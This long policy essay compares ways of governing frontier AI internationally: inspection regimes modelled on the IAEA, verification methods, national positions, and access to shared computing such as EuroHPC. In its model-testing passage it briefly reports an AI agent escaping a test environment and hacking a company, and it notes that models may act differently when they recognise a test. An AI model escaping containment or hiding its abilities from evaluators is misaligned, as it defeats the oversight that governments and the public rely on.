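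How this system would be established is more worrying than its design. If the leading countries refused to join, France, Britain and other willing states would announce deliberately vague limits on AI development outside a common regime. They would warn of responses that could escalate from market restrictions to sabotage and, eventually, missile strikes on data centres. The proposal calls this a warning rather than a threat because the countries warned would benefit from cooperating, but Washington might well see it as a threat. A government that joined to avoid such strikes would not have joined freely, even though it would have a veto inside the regime.

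## Inspection and common rules without joint development

Under an inspection agreement, a country would keep its own AI developers and let outsiders check that those developers respect agreed limits. The country would give up less than a member of MAGIC, which would have to end its own frontier work, but it would have to let foreign officials see things on its territory that it would normally keep secret.

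In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single institution had faded less than a year later, because the problems and actors were too varied for one body and the geopolitics was too complicated. The search revived in September 2026, when 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance with common standards.

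### How nuclear inspection works

A state normally consents to nuclear inspection twice, first by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and then by signing a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under the standard agreement, the state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and sample, and they install seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. On routine inspections, they go to agreed points in declared sites. The state may reject individual inspectors.

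Those checks are much better at showing that a declaration is accurate than at showing that it is complete. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must also report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The host can cover equipment or restrict the route to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still check what they came to check. The protocol is voluntary, so a state that has never signed it can refuse such a visit without breaking a commitment.

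When a state refuses an inspection it has agreed to, IAEA inspectors cannot force entry. They report to the agency's board of 35 governments, which can find the state in non-compliance by majority vote and refer it to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw technical help, but only the Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

North Korea tested each of these steps. In 1992 the agency's samples suggested the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. The Security Council called on it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, froze its reactors under a 1994 deal with the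 United States, then left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given other governments 13 years' warning, and an inspectorate probably can't be expected to do more.

The bigger difficulty in copying the IAEA is that the NPT requires full inspection only of states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept visits at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate that followed this model would inspect countries such as Portugal but exempt the United States and China, where nearly all the dangerous work happens.

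The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model in this respect. Its rules are the same for every member, and its inspectors visit private chemical plants in both the United States and China. It also lets one member demand a surprise inspection of another, although no member is known to have done so.

### What inspectors could check in AI

In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which also produced the blueprint for joint development, published *Verification for International AI Governance*, in which Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues examine how states could tell whether others were keeping an AI agreement. The same year, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches to verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people,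 for example through whistleblower protections. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build many of these technologies or test them against determined attempts to cheat.

The checks below run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| What inspectors check | What they need | What they can learn | How a state could evade them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, visits to count | Who holds how much computing power | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
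| Data centres | Satellite images, power records, site visits | Where the large clusters are | Many small sites |
| Training runs | Logs, saved copies of the weights, a way to repeat part of the work | What the chips were used for | Undeclared chips, falsified logs |
| Models | Access to the model, ideally before release | What the model can do | Showing inspectors a weaker version |

Counting chips reveals little beyond how many there are and who has them. New chips are fairly easy to track because TSMC makes almost all the leading ones, but existing chips are harder to track. If the world has 17.1 million H100 equivalents, as Stanford HAI estimates, a register that missed 1% of them would miss 171,000. Those chips could together reach MAGIC's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about four hours at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. A cheat would still have to gather them in one place or link them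 well, which would make them easier to find.

Large sites are hard to hide because of their electricity use. Colossus 2 draws about 0.84 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, not counting cooling, so a cluster of 100,000 would need 84 megawatts and would show up in grid records and satellite images. A cluster of 1,000 would need less than one megawatt and could sit in an ordinary commercial building. The feasibility of inspection from the outside therefore depends heavily on where an agreement sets its limit. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets a very low one. It prohibits training above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents. The monitoring threshold is sensible because 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training cap, but a government would have to let inspectors into a great many universities and small companies.

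An inspector who knows where the chips are still cannot tell whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To make this checkable, the developer can save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. The inspector then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and checks that the result matches the saved copy, allowing for small numerical differences. Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 5% of them. An inspector who repeats 60 has a 95% chance of picking at least one false interval (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), using 0.6% as much computation as the original run. If the developer has falsified only 0.5%, the inspector needs to repeat about 600 for the same chance.

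The arithmetic is encouraging, but to repeat the run the inspector has to handle the weights and training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. The two sides could instead do the repeat run inside the host's data centre, on a machine that both have examined and that reports only whether the results match. Both sides would find it hard to trust that machine, and the method cannot detect chips that the developer never declared. Monitoring the traffic between chips is less intrusive. Heavy traffic can be a sign of a large training run, since ordinary large runs need a lot of it, but methods such as DiLoCo need less, which makes traffic a less reliable sign.

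Testing a model is the most direct check, because governments care about what it can do, not how many operations went into it. If inspectors only send the model questions and read its answers, they learn few of the developer's secrets. But for a serious assessment they would want a version without safeguards, and perhaps the weights. The test site also needs good security. *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* (Seers, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A poor result doesn't prove that a model is weak, since it may behave differently when it recognises a test, and later training or better tools can make it stronger.

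A useful agreement could start with the first two checks and model tests, and leave the inspection of training runs until the technology is ready. AI inspectors would be at a disadvantage compared with the IAEA because they would have no fixed quantity to look for. The IAEA looks for a physical substance in known amounts, and treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb.

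### The September 2026 call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the appeal for a new institution on 21 September 2026. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
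2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds.

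The signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. The official page of 21 September does not list Britain, China, Japan, South Korea or the United States. It also does not list France, though press lists disagree about whether France signed. The statement remained open for other leaders to endorse. The Netherlands was the only signatory country with a strong hold on chip-making, so the group could not yet use chip supplies in the way Leicht suggests for a joint project.

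The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times points out that it creates no UN agency or compulsory testing regime and sets no technical thresholds. Governments would still have to negotiate all of these. The wording is also careful. Leaders can agree to "explore" an institution without agreeing to let it into their data centres, and an institution that can "enable" verification might only publish methods for national regulators to use. Still, the third demand goes further than most statements by heads of government because it mentions verification.

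Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the call is a distraction. According to cash.ch, he argues that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while those companies carried on. He says the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expects that prison sentences for executives, or fines in the billions, would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour.

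Spielkamp is right that much of the first demand needs no treaty. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. European governments gave the Commission this power without seeking US approval. But a company can keep its strongest model out of Europe or use it only internally, and European law cannot make the US government report an incident at an American laboratory. Enforcing existing law doesn't conflict with negotiating an institution, and a regulator that has inspected a few models would know much better what to ask for in a treaty.

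### The United States and China

The US government had rejected international oversight well before the call. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. President Trump repeated this at the General Assembly a year later, the day after the Finnish and Norwegian launch, and promised to resist any "globalist scheme of control", according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) shows that when Trump defended the right of nations to remain sovereign in the same speech, he was referring to migration.

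Trump gave a more practical reason a few days later. He said the United States was leading China by at least a year, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". This objection is partly about secrecy, and inspectors who count chips or receive only a yes-or-no result would learn much less than Trump seems to fear. But Trump also said that the country would not slow down, and confidentiality would not persuade a government that objects to the limits themselves.

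Washington's position changed in 2026, when Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in late September on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with talks due in November, and on a separate channel for handling AI-related incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

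A hotline falls far short of inspection because each government chooses what to tell the other. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that Guterres had urged the two countries that week to follow the example of US-Soviet talks during the Cold War. That example suggests that a hotline can be a step towards inspection, but that progress may be slow. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, which they checked mainly by satellite. They did not sign a treaty allowing them to inspect each other's missile bases until 1987.

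The US government has also become more willing to oversee AI at home, as it showed when it shut down Fable 5. In July the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body that would test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, any model, American or foreign, would have to pass the tests to enter the US market. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, but that Hassabis did not explain how the body would compel Chinese developers to take part. If the body became the world's tester, other countries would depend on American judgements about safety as well as on American models.

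China invokes sovereignty much more openly. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls on AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American export controls. It also supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. A year later Xi said that no single country should dominate AI.

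These positions appeal to countries that want access to AI and fear being cut off, but they contain much less about inspection. A body devoted to cooperation could train officials and share models without visiting a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing could invoke its principle of sovereignty to keep inspectors out. Still, China already accepts international inspection of its chemical plants, so its language on sovereignty doesn't rule out an agreement. It more likely means China would insist on equal treatment with the United States, which an effective inspectorate would need to provide anyway.

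### Canada and Britain

Canada signed the September call, and Prime Minister Mark Carney also suggested an AI safety board similar to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the G20 countries and a few others watch for risks to the world's financial system. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with G7 colleagues on 22 September. It would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, but had not yet been launched. Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, had earlier proposed a similarly named "Geotechnology Stability Board" to protect geopolitical stability from rapid change caused by AI.

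The FSB is attractive because it requires governments to give up little. It has no treaty, decides by consensus and makes recommendations that each member carries out under its own law. The United States and China both belong to it. However, the work of examining banks is left to national supervisors, who have legal powers to see the books. A board that tested AI models before release would need either the same powers or the companies' permission, so Canada's plan in effect calls for two institutions: an easily created committee of governments and a testing laboratory that would be difficult to set up.

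Canada has also been cautious about taking the lead. When asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and to the country's $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

Britain did not sign the call. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a single set of global principles and standards, incorporating Norway's initiative and others. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups drew up principles that each country then implemented, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

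Burnham later proposed a "Manchester Compact", which leaders would agree at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. Its four safeguards would be human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and benefits for the public. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 met in Miami. Dedicated AI legislation in Britain has to wait for the international talks, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

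The former minister Darren Jones criticised Burnham for staying apart from Britain's "natural allies", but suggested that the government wants to stay aligned with Washington to keep the AI Security Institute's special access to American models. If so, Britain's ability to inspect AI limits its freedom to call for inspection by others, a kind of interference that a sovereign government would want to avoid.

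Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on global safeguards through the G20 but needs the support of the United States and China. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico article, reports that a senior figure familiar with the government's discussions spoke instead of something like a "coalition of the willing". A G20 agreement would probably cover every frontier developer but contain only weak principles, while a coalition of the willing might produce stronger rules that apply to hardly any of those developers.

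### Should the inspectorate or the laboratory come first?

Supporters of common rules often say that governments should agree on limits and build an inspectorate before they consider a joint laboratory. They see a shortage of enforcement rather than research. Governments have also worked in this order before. They signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, added specific limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later, and tightened those limits as the science improved. Inspection is also cheap. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear safeguards, well under 1% of the yearly cost of Leicht's joint project.

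The reply is that countries without frontier AI have little power to obtain an inspectorate. They can call for one, but they can't make the United States or China open data centres to inspectors. The nuclear precedent supports this, since states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections themselves but never gained the right to inspect the arsenals of nuclear-armed states. The European Council on Foreign Relations therefore prioritises guaranteed access to frontier models and recommends that middle powers pool their development. On this view, they should build a joint laboratory first, then negotiate rules from a stronger position.

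The reply is right about power, but a joint project is probably not the remedy. The project would be most vulnerable to American pressure before it had a good model, and even if it succeeded, the United States would not have to accept inspectors. Some American officials might see a new competitor as another reason to continue developing advanced AI.

Middle powers can also draw leverage from their markets and expertise. The EU can make tests a condition of selling to its hundreds of millions of consumers, much as Hassabis would for the American market. Companies that want those customers must then accept inspection, whether or not their governments have signed an agreement. Britain's institute gained access to American models because it was skilled at testing them, even though the British government owned no frontier model. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*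 counts safety capability and diplomatic weight among the assets that Britain could turn into leverage, although it also says the country should be able to cope if it loses access to AI.

This suggests starting with a shared testing institute among willing countries. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a proposal for such an authority, separate from the United States and China. Members could pool staff, recognise one another's tests and share incident reports. They would have little to inspect at first, but they could open their own developers, such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere, to the institute's inspectors and learn which methods work before asking anyone else to accept them.

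They would also have a plan ready if the politics changed suddenly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious. Governments in a hurry tend to take whatever plan is available. The Additional Protocol came out of such a crisis, but governments still took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to agree on it.

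However, an inspectorate would not give its members any AI. If one had existed in June 2026, it might have settled whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to withdraw, and perhaps shortened the shutdown, but a health ministry in Madrid would still have had to wait for Washington to restore the service. Countries that mainly fear losing their supply therefore have reason to support inspection, but also to seek access contracts, computing power or a model of their own.

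## Who gets access to shared computing power and finished models

A government that wants a more secure supply of AI can bargain with its partners for time on shared machines, use of a finished model over the internet, a copy of the model's weights, or a share of the revenue. Proposals for joint projects often call all of these "access" or "benefits", even though a partner can withdraw some of them within minutes and others hardly at all.

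### Four kinds of access

Access to shared computing power lets a country's researchers run their own programs on chips they don't own. The operator or the host country's government can cut off access, but the researchers keep any model they have already trained and downloaded. Shared computing power therefore helps build national capacity, provided the country has people who can train or adapt a model.

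Most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic use models through an interface that sends requests to the company's servers and returns answers, so they need no AI chips and few specialists of their own. The company or its government can cut them off at once, as happened in June 2026. The company can also limit their use of the service or replace the model with a weaker one.

A supplier can't easily take back a copy of the weights, but it can refuse to renew the licence or send later versions. Running the model also costs money. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 25 chips and in practice about 32. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting 32 chips would cost about $840,000 a year. One copy can serve only a limited number of people at a time, so a national service would cost many times more.

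A share of the revenue, like the shares in Bostrom's plan, gives a country money but no right to use the model. The money could partly make up for lost jobs and taxes if foreign AI replaced local workers. It would help during a shutdown like June's only if another supplier sold a comparable model.

| What the country receives | Who can withdraw it | What the country keeps | What it mainly secures |
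|---|---|---|---|
| Machine time | The operator or the host government | Models already trained, and skills | Capacity |
| Use through an interface | The supplier or its government | Past answers | Supply, while the promise holds |
| A copy of the weights | Nobody, in practice, unless someone else controls the chips | The current version | Supply of that version, and freedom from interference |
| A share of revenue | Whoever pays it | Money already received | Income |

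None of the four changes a country's legal authority over AI at home, unless the supplier attaches conditions to it.

### Terms for members and outsiders

One option that Abecassis and colleagues leave to the founders is to scale each member's access to its contribution. This works well for computing time, since a member that pays 4% of the cost can have 4% of the hours, but badly for model weights, since 4% of a model is useless. The project would instead have to limit something such as the number of users, the permitted uses, or how soon a member gets each new version. Small contributors would then still get models later or with more restrictions, which is the problem they joined the project to escape.

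A better arrangement would give every member the same model weights and divide only computing time and revenue according to contribution. Larger members might object that a country paying 1% gets the same model as one paying 30%. A minimum contribution would partly answer that objection, and each extra copy of the weights costs the project almost nothing.

MacAskill's proposal for a US-led project, published by Forethought, sets much more detailed terms for non-members. A non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission, and has not attacked a member. It can then buy cheap, restricted access to some models through an interface, and trade in products made with AI. It also receives some equity, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate its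 sovereignty.

Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade. Members vote on which countries are in good standing, under rules that might at first let the United States decide alone.

Even a country in good standing would remain very dependent. It would not have the model's weights, and the draft treaty lists the right to buy frontier chips only among the benefits of membership. The organisation promising to respect the country's sovereignty would also be the only one able to break that promise, and a country without comparable AI might not be able to tell if it had.

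### Is the consent free?

One way to apply Krasner's distinction between contract and coercion is to ask whether refusing an offer would leave a country worse off than never having received it. A country that declined to join the middle-power partnership would depend on American and Chinese suppliers as much as it does today. Refusing MacAskill's terms would mean losing existing trade, so consent to them would not be entirely free.

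MacAskill proposes the threat to give countries outside the project an incentive to meet minimal safety standards. The Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, is a respectable precedent. But the protocol's members were giving up those chemicals themselves, whereas the founders of MacAskill's project would go on training the kind of model they forbade to others. The project could also change the compute limit later, so outsiders would be accepting a rule that others could tighten.

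Some countries would give up much more than others by accepting the terms. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 10²⁷ operations would take 1,000 H100s about 80 years and cost roughly $2 billion in rented computing power. That is beyond Malawi's reach in the near future but within that of France, which is not among the founders and would have more reason to resent the terms.

Ho and colleagues suggest a gentler incentive in their 2023 survey of possible institutions. Their Frontier AI Collaborative could offer its technology to countries that agree to regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military use. A country that declined would lose only the extra benefit. They also mention restricting AI imports from countries that lack an international safety certificate, which would be closer to MacAskill's threat.

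### What poorer countries would gain

Ho and colleagues give three reasons why private developers might serve poorer societies badly. The developers' models may not work well in local languages or reflect local values, their prices may be too high, and they may refuse the deeper access that people need to adapt a model. The Collaborative would buy or develop suitable models, charge fair prices, and help with education and infrastructure. One of its precedents is Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines.

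The Collaborative's proponents have serious doubts about it. They are unsure whether it would do more good than other development projects, and the obstacles go well beyond access to a model. Powerful general-purpose systems are also hard to share widely without spreading dangerous abilities, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some states or require them to accept rules first.

The spread of open-weight models since 2023 supports the first doubt. A university in Malawi can already download a capable model for free, but it may lack the chips, reliable electricity and staff to run the model for a national health service. A joint project that supplied only another model would not provide these.

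MacAskill's proposal would give most people only a modest amount of money. It reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. Suppose 190 countries with a total of 8.2 billion people qualified, and the project paid out $1 trillion a year in profit. A country of 50 million would receive about $570 million, or $11 per person. An island state of 100,000 would receive about $260 million, or $2,600 per person. If AI did most of the world's work, profits might be many times higher, but the split would still favour very small states per person.

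Access through an interface is probably the most useful kind for a country with few chips, and also the easiest to withdraw. Ho and colleagues mention the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as a possible template for dealing with this problem. The bank holds a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails. An AI version could keep a copy of the weights with a neutral operator, which would run the model for countries that the main supplier had cut off for political reasons. The operator would need its own chips and enough security to prevent theft of the weights.

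### How EuroHPC shares machines

The closest thing to a shared pool of AI computing power today is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public-private body that funds and manages supercomputers. Its members include the EU, EU member states and several other countries. According to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026), EuroHPC has a budget of €8.2 billion, 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", which give AI developers computing power and support.

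The EU now wants to add up to seven AI gigafactories. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026) sets the terms. A consortium, usually led by companies, builds and runs each gigafactory. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, participating countries pay at least as much as the EU, and the consortium covers the rest and the running costs.

The EU can either own a share of the equipment that matches its contribution for at least five years or buy machine time in advance. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that EuroHPC and the participating governments will buy time together in the current round. They will therefore hold a contract with the consortium instead of a share of the hardware. With either method, each public funder gets machine time in proportion to what it pays.

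Voting power does not always match financial contributions. The EU has half of the votes on which consortia to select and how to allocate the EU's own machine time, and its member states share the other half. A decision needs the support of the EU and of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of their combined population. The European Commission, which votes for the EU, therefore has a veto. Participating countries outside the EU have no vote on these matters.

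Each gigafactory also has a public oversight body, which must approve changes of ownership, moves of critical assets out of the EU, and sensitive deals with foreign users. When EuroHPC makes decisions about that body, countries vote in proportion to what they have committed to the gigafactory, and a decision needs 75% of all votes. If the EU also keeps half of these votes, a government that pays the whole national share holds the other half and can block any of these decisions.

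Public bodies, small companies doing research and some EU-funded projects can use the EU's computing time for free. EuroHPC can also give time to European projects that develop open frontier models. It would choose these projects by competition, and the developers would have to make their models widely available to European authorities, scientists and businesses. This is the closest the regulation comes to joint model development, and it would probably give member states the model weights, which are the most durable kind of access.

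### The state of the gigafactories

EuroHPC opened the call for tenders on 30 July 2026, with two project sizes and two construction phases. The processor numbers below come from Agence Europe and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

| | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Processors per project, phase one | 25,000 | About 50,000 |
| Processors per project, phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 |
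| EU money per project, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU's share is €1 billion in phase one and €4 billion in phase two. National governments would match this, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. Only the first billion is available so far. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have not yet agreed on, according to *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, a Fakti.bg article relaying another outlet's reporting.

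Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that Brussels had received no offers and was extending the deadline to 3 December. Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days, so the lack of offers was weak evidence of failure. But on 5 November EuroHPC JU (2026) gave the medium-sized projects until 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures. The large projects now have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

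Several groups are preparing bids for AI gigafactories. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a bid that would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden to reduce reliance on any single location. Telefónica leads another bid with the Spanish government and Santander. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is wary of the economics.

Public buyers could take up to 34% of the machine time, but their money covers none of the cost of buildings, networks, staff or electricity. The consortium has to recover those costs from paying customers. People involved in the bidding told Fakti.bg's source that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They estimated that current demand is about 30% training and 70% inference, while the tender requires an even split.

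Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the chips would also remain American. The letters of intent the Commission has signed with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm would not override a US export ban.

### Canada joins

Canada joined the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking on 30 October 2026, at a summit with the EU in Montréal, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network* lists Norway, Switzerland, Britain, Israel and Turkey as existing members from outside the EU.

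Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply for time on JUPITER, the German supercomputer, but Canada so far has no guaranteed hours. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, adds that Canada is building its own public AI supercomputer under an $890 million programme, and that its AI minister is open to adding it to the European network.

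Canada also has less say than an EU member. It can't host a gigafactory, and it has no vote on which consortia win or on who may use the EU's share of the computing time. The regulation seems to let Canada pay into a particular gigafactory and receive computing time and votes in proportion to what it pays. Canada gave up very little in return, since it keeps its own machines and can still buy from American companies. The arrangement is clearly a contract in Krasner's terms.

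The membership terms do not cover the physical connection to shared computers, which is a weak point. McLauchlan reports that roughly 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States, so a Canadian laboratory might reach a computer in Germany through American cables. Canada and the EU plan to take the first steps towards a direct transatlantic data cable.

### The distance to a frontier model

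JUPITER has 24,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Even if nobody else used it, it would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, which Colossus 2 could do in about 20 days. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER is among the world's ten most powerful systems, but that ranking is based on the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations, and AI companies rarely enter their clusters. The French machine planned for 2026 in the blueprint is now due in 2027.

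The gigafactories would narrow the gap but not close it. Together, the seven sites would have at least 250,000 processors in phase one and 600,000 in phase two. If each processor equals 2.5 H100s, that is 625,000 H100 equivalents in phase one and 1.5 million in phase two. The phase two total is about as much computing power as Colossus 2 has today. The public share of phase one would be at most about 210,000 H100 equivalents, a seventh of Colossus 2, split among seven sites and many users.

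Construction of the gigafactories should start in 2027, and the first sites must begin operating within 18 months of signature. If the current trend continues, the largest private site will be about ten times bigger by late 2028 than Colossus 2 is now. The gigafactories may use better chips than assumed here, but probably not ten times better. The Council of the EU describes the most advanced existing AI factories as capable of developing "mainly middle-range AI models".

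Leicht told reporters that cooperation of this kind will not help without "massive buildouts" while the United States builds gigawatt-scale clusters. That is true for reaching the frontier, but a hospital group could adapt an open model to its own records with a few dozen chips, and EuroHPC already serves users of that size. EuroHPC also lacks a single team with the authority and budget to train one large model, and more chips would not provide one. It divides its computing time among many users, who each decide what to build.

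### Shared companies and open models

Canada and Germany are cooperating through companies and research groups as well as computers. They formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 and have since announced investments in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit for safer AI. They have also agreed to support the Canadian AI company Cohere after its merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). Germany's digital minister calls the approach "sovereignty through partnership".

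McLauchlan describes the merger as effectively an acquisition by Cohere. Canada is also taking a stake of up to $1.6 billion in the company. Even the full amount is less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so it will not pay for a frontier model.

The deal is a good test of whether a partner's company can count as sovereign. Germany gave up control of a small national champion for a link to a larger one based in Toronto. Canada would have legal power over that company's exports, much as the United States has over Anthropic's. German ministries can reduce this risk by insisting on a copy of the weights, or the two governments could promise not to use export controls against each other's customers. Canada's stake would give it a share of any profit and perhaps some influence.

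In September 2025, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with published weights, training data and methods. Public AI, the group behind the "Airbus for AI" proposal, offers the model free to the public, and companies and public institutions in several countries contribute the computing power to run it.

This service pools computing power for inference, whereas the blueprint would pool it for training. Its advantage over an ordinary interface is that anyone can copy the model, Apertus. If one contributor withdraws its machines, another can run the same weights, and a country that distrusts all the contributors can run its own copy. The larger version has 70 billion weights, which fit on two H100s. But Apertus is far from the frontier, so it suits translation or work with public documents better than defending a power grid.

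### A club of middle powers

The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes bringing such efforts together in an EU-led club, whose partners could include Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would jointly research new ways to develop advanced AI. France and Germany have already announced a Frontier AI Initiative, which 30 leading researchers are to back, and the Council hopes other middle powers will set up similar programmes and link them. Members would also share computing power, because turning even a cheaper method into a useful product would probably require a lot of it.

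Under the Council's plan, the EU would open its gigafactories to partners that paid a reasonable contribution and offered access to their own machines. Canada's entry into EuroHPC is a step in this direction, though Canada's own supercomputer does not exist yet. Reciprocal access is more secure than a one-way promise, because a country that cuts off a partner loses access to that partner's machines. This protection is weak when one side has far more to offer. The plan also does not specify whether members would receive the weights of any model they developed together.

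The club would also promote AI exports and training in poorer countries, which now often have to choose between American and Chinese systems. A third supplier could help them get better terms from the other two, even if they never bought from it, but only if its model were good enough that a government might switch to it. For now, the club could offer poorer countries computing time and help running open models, which would at least ease the shortages of chips and staff that Ho and colleagues worried about.
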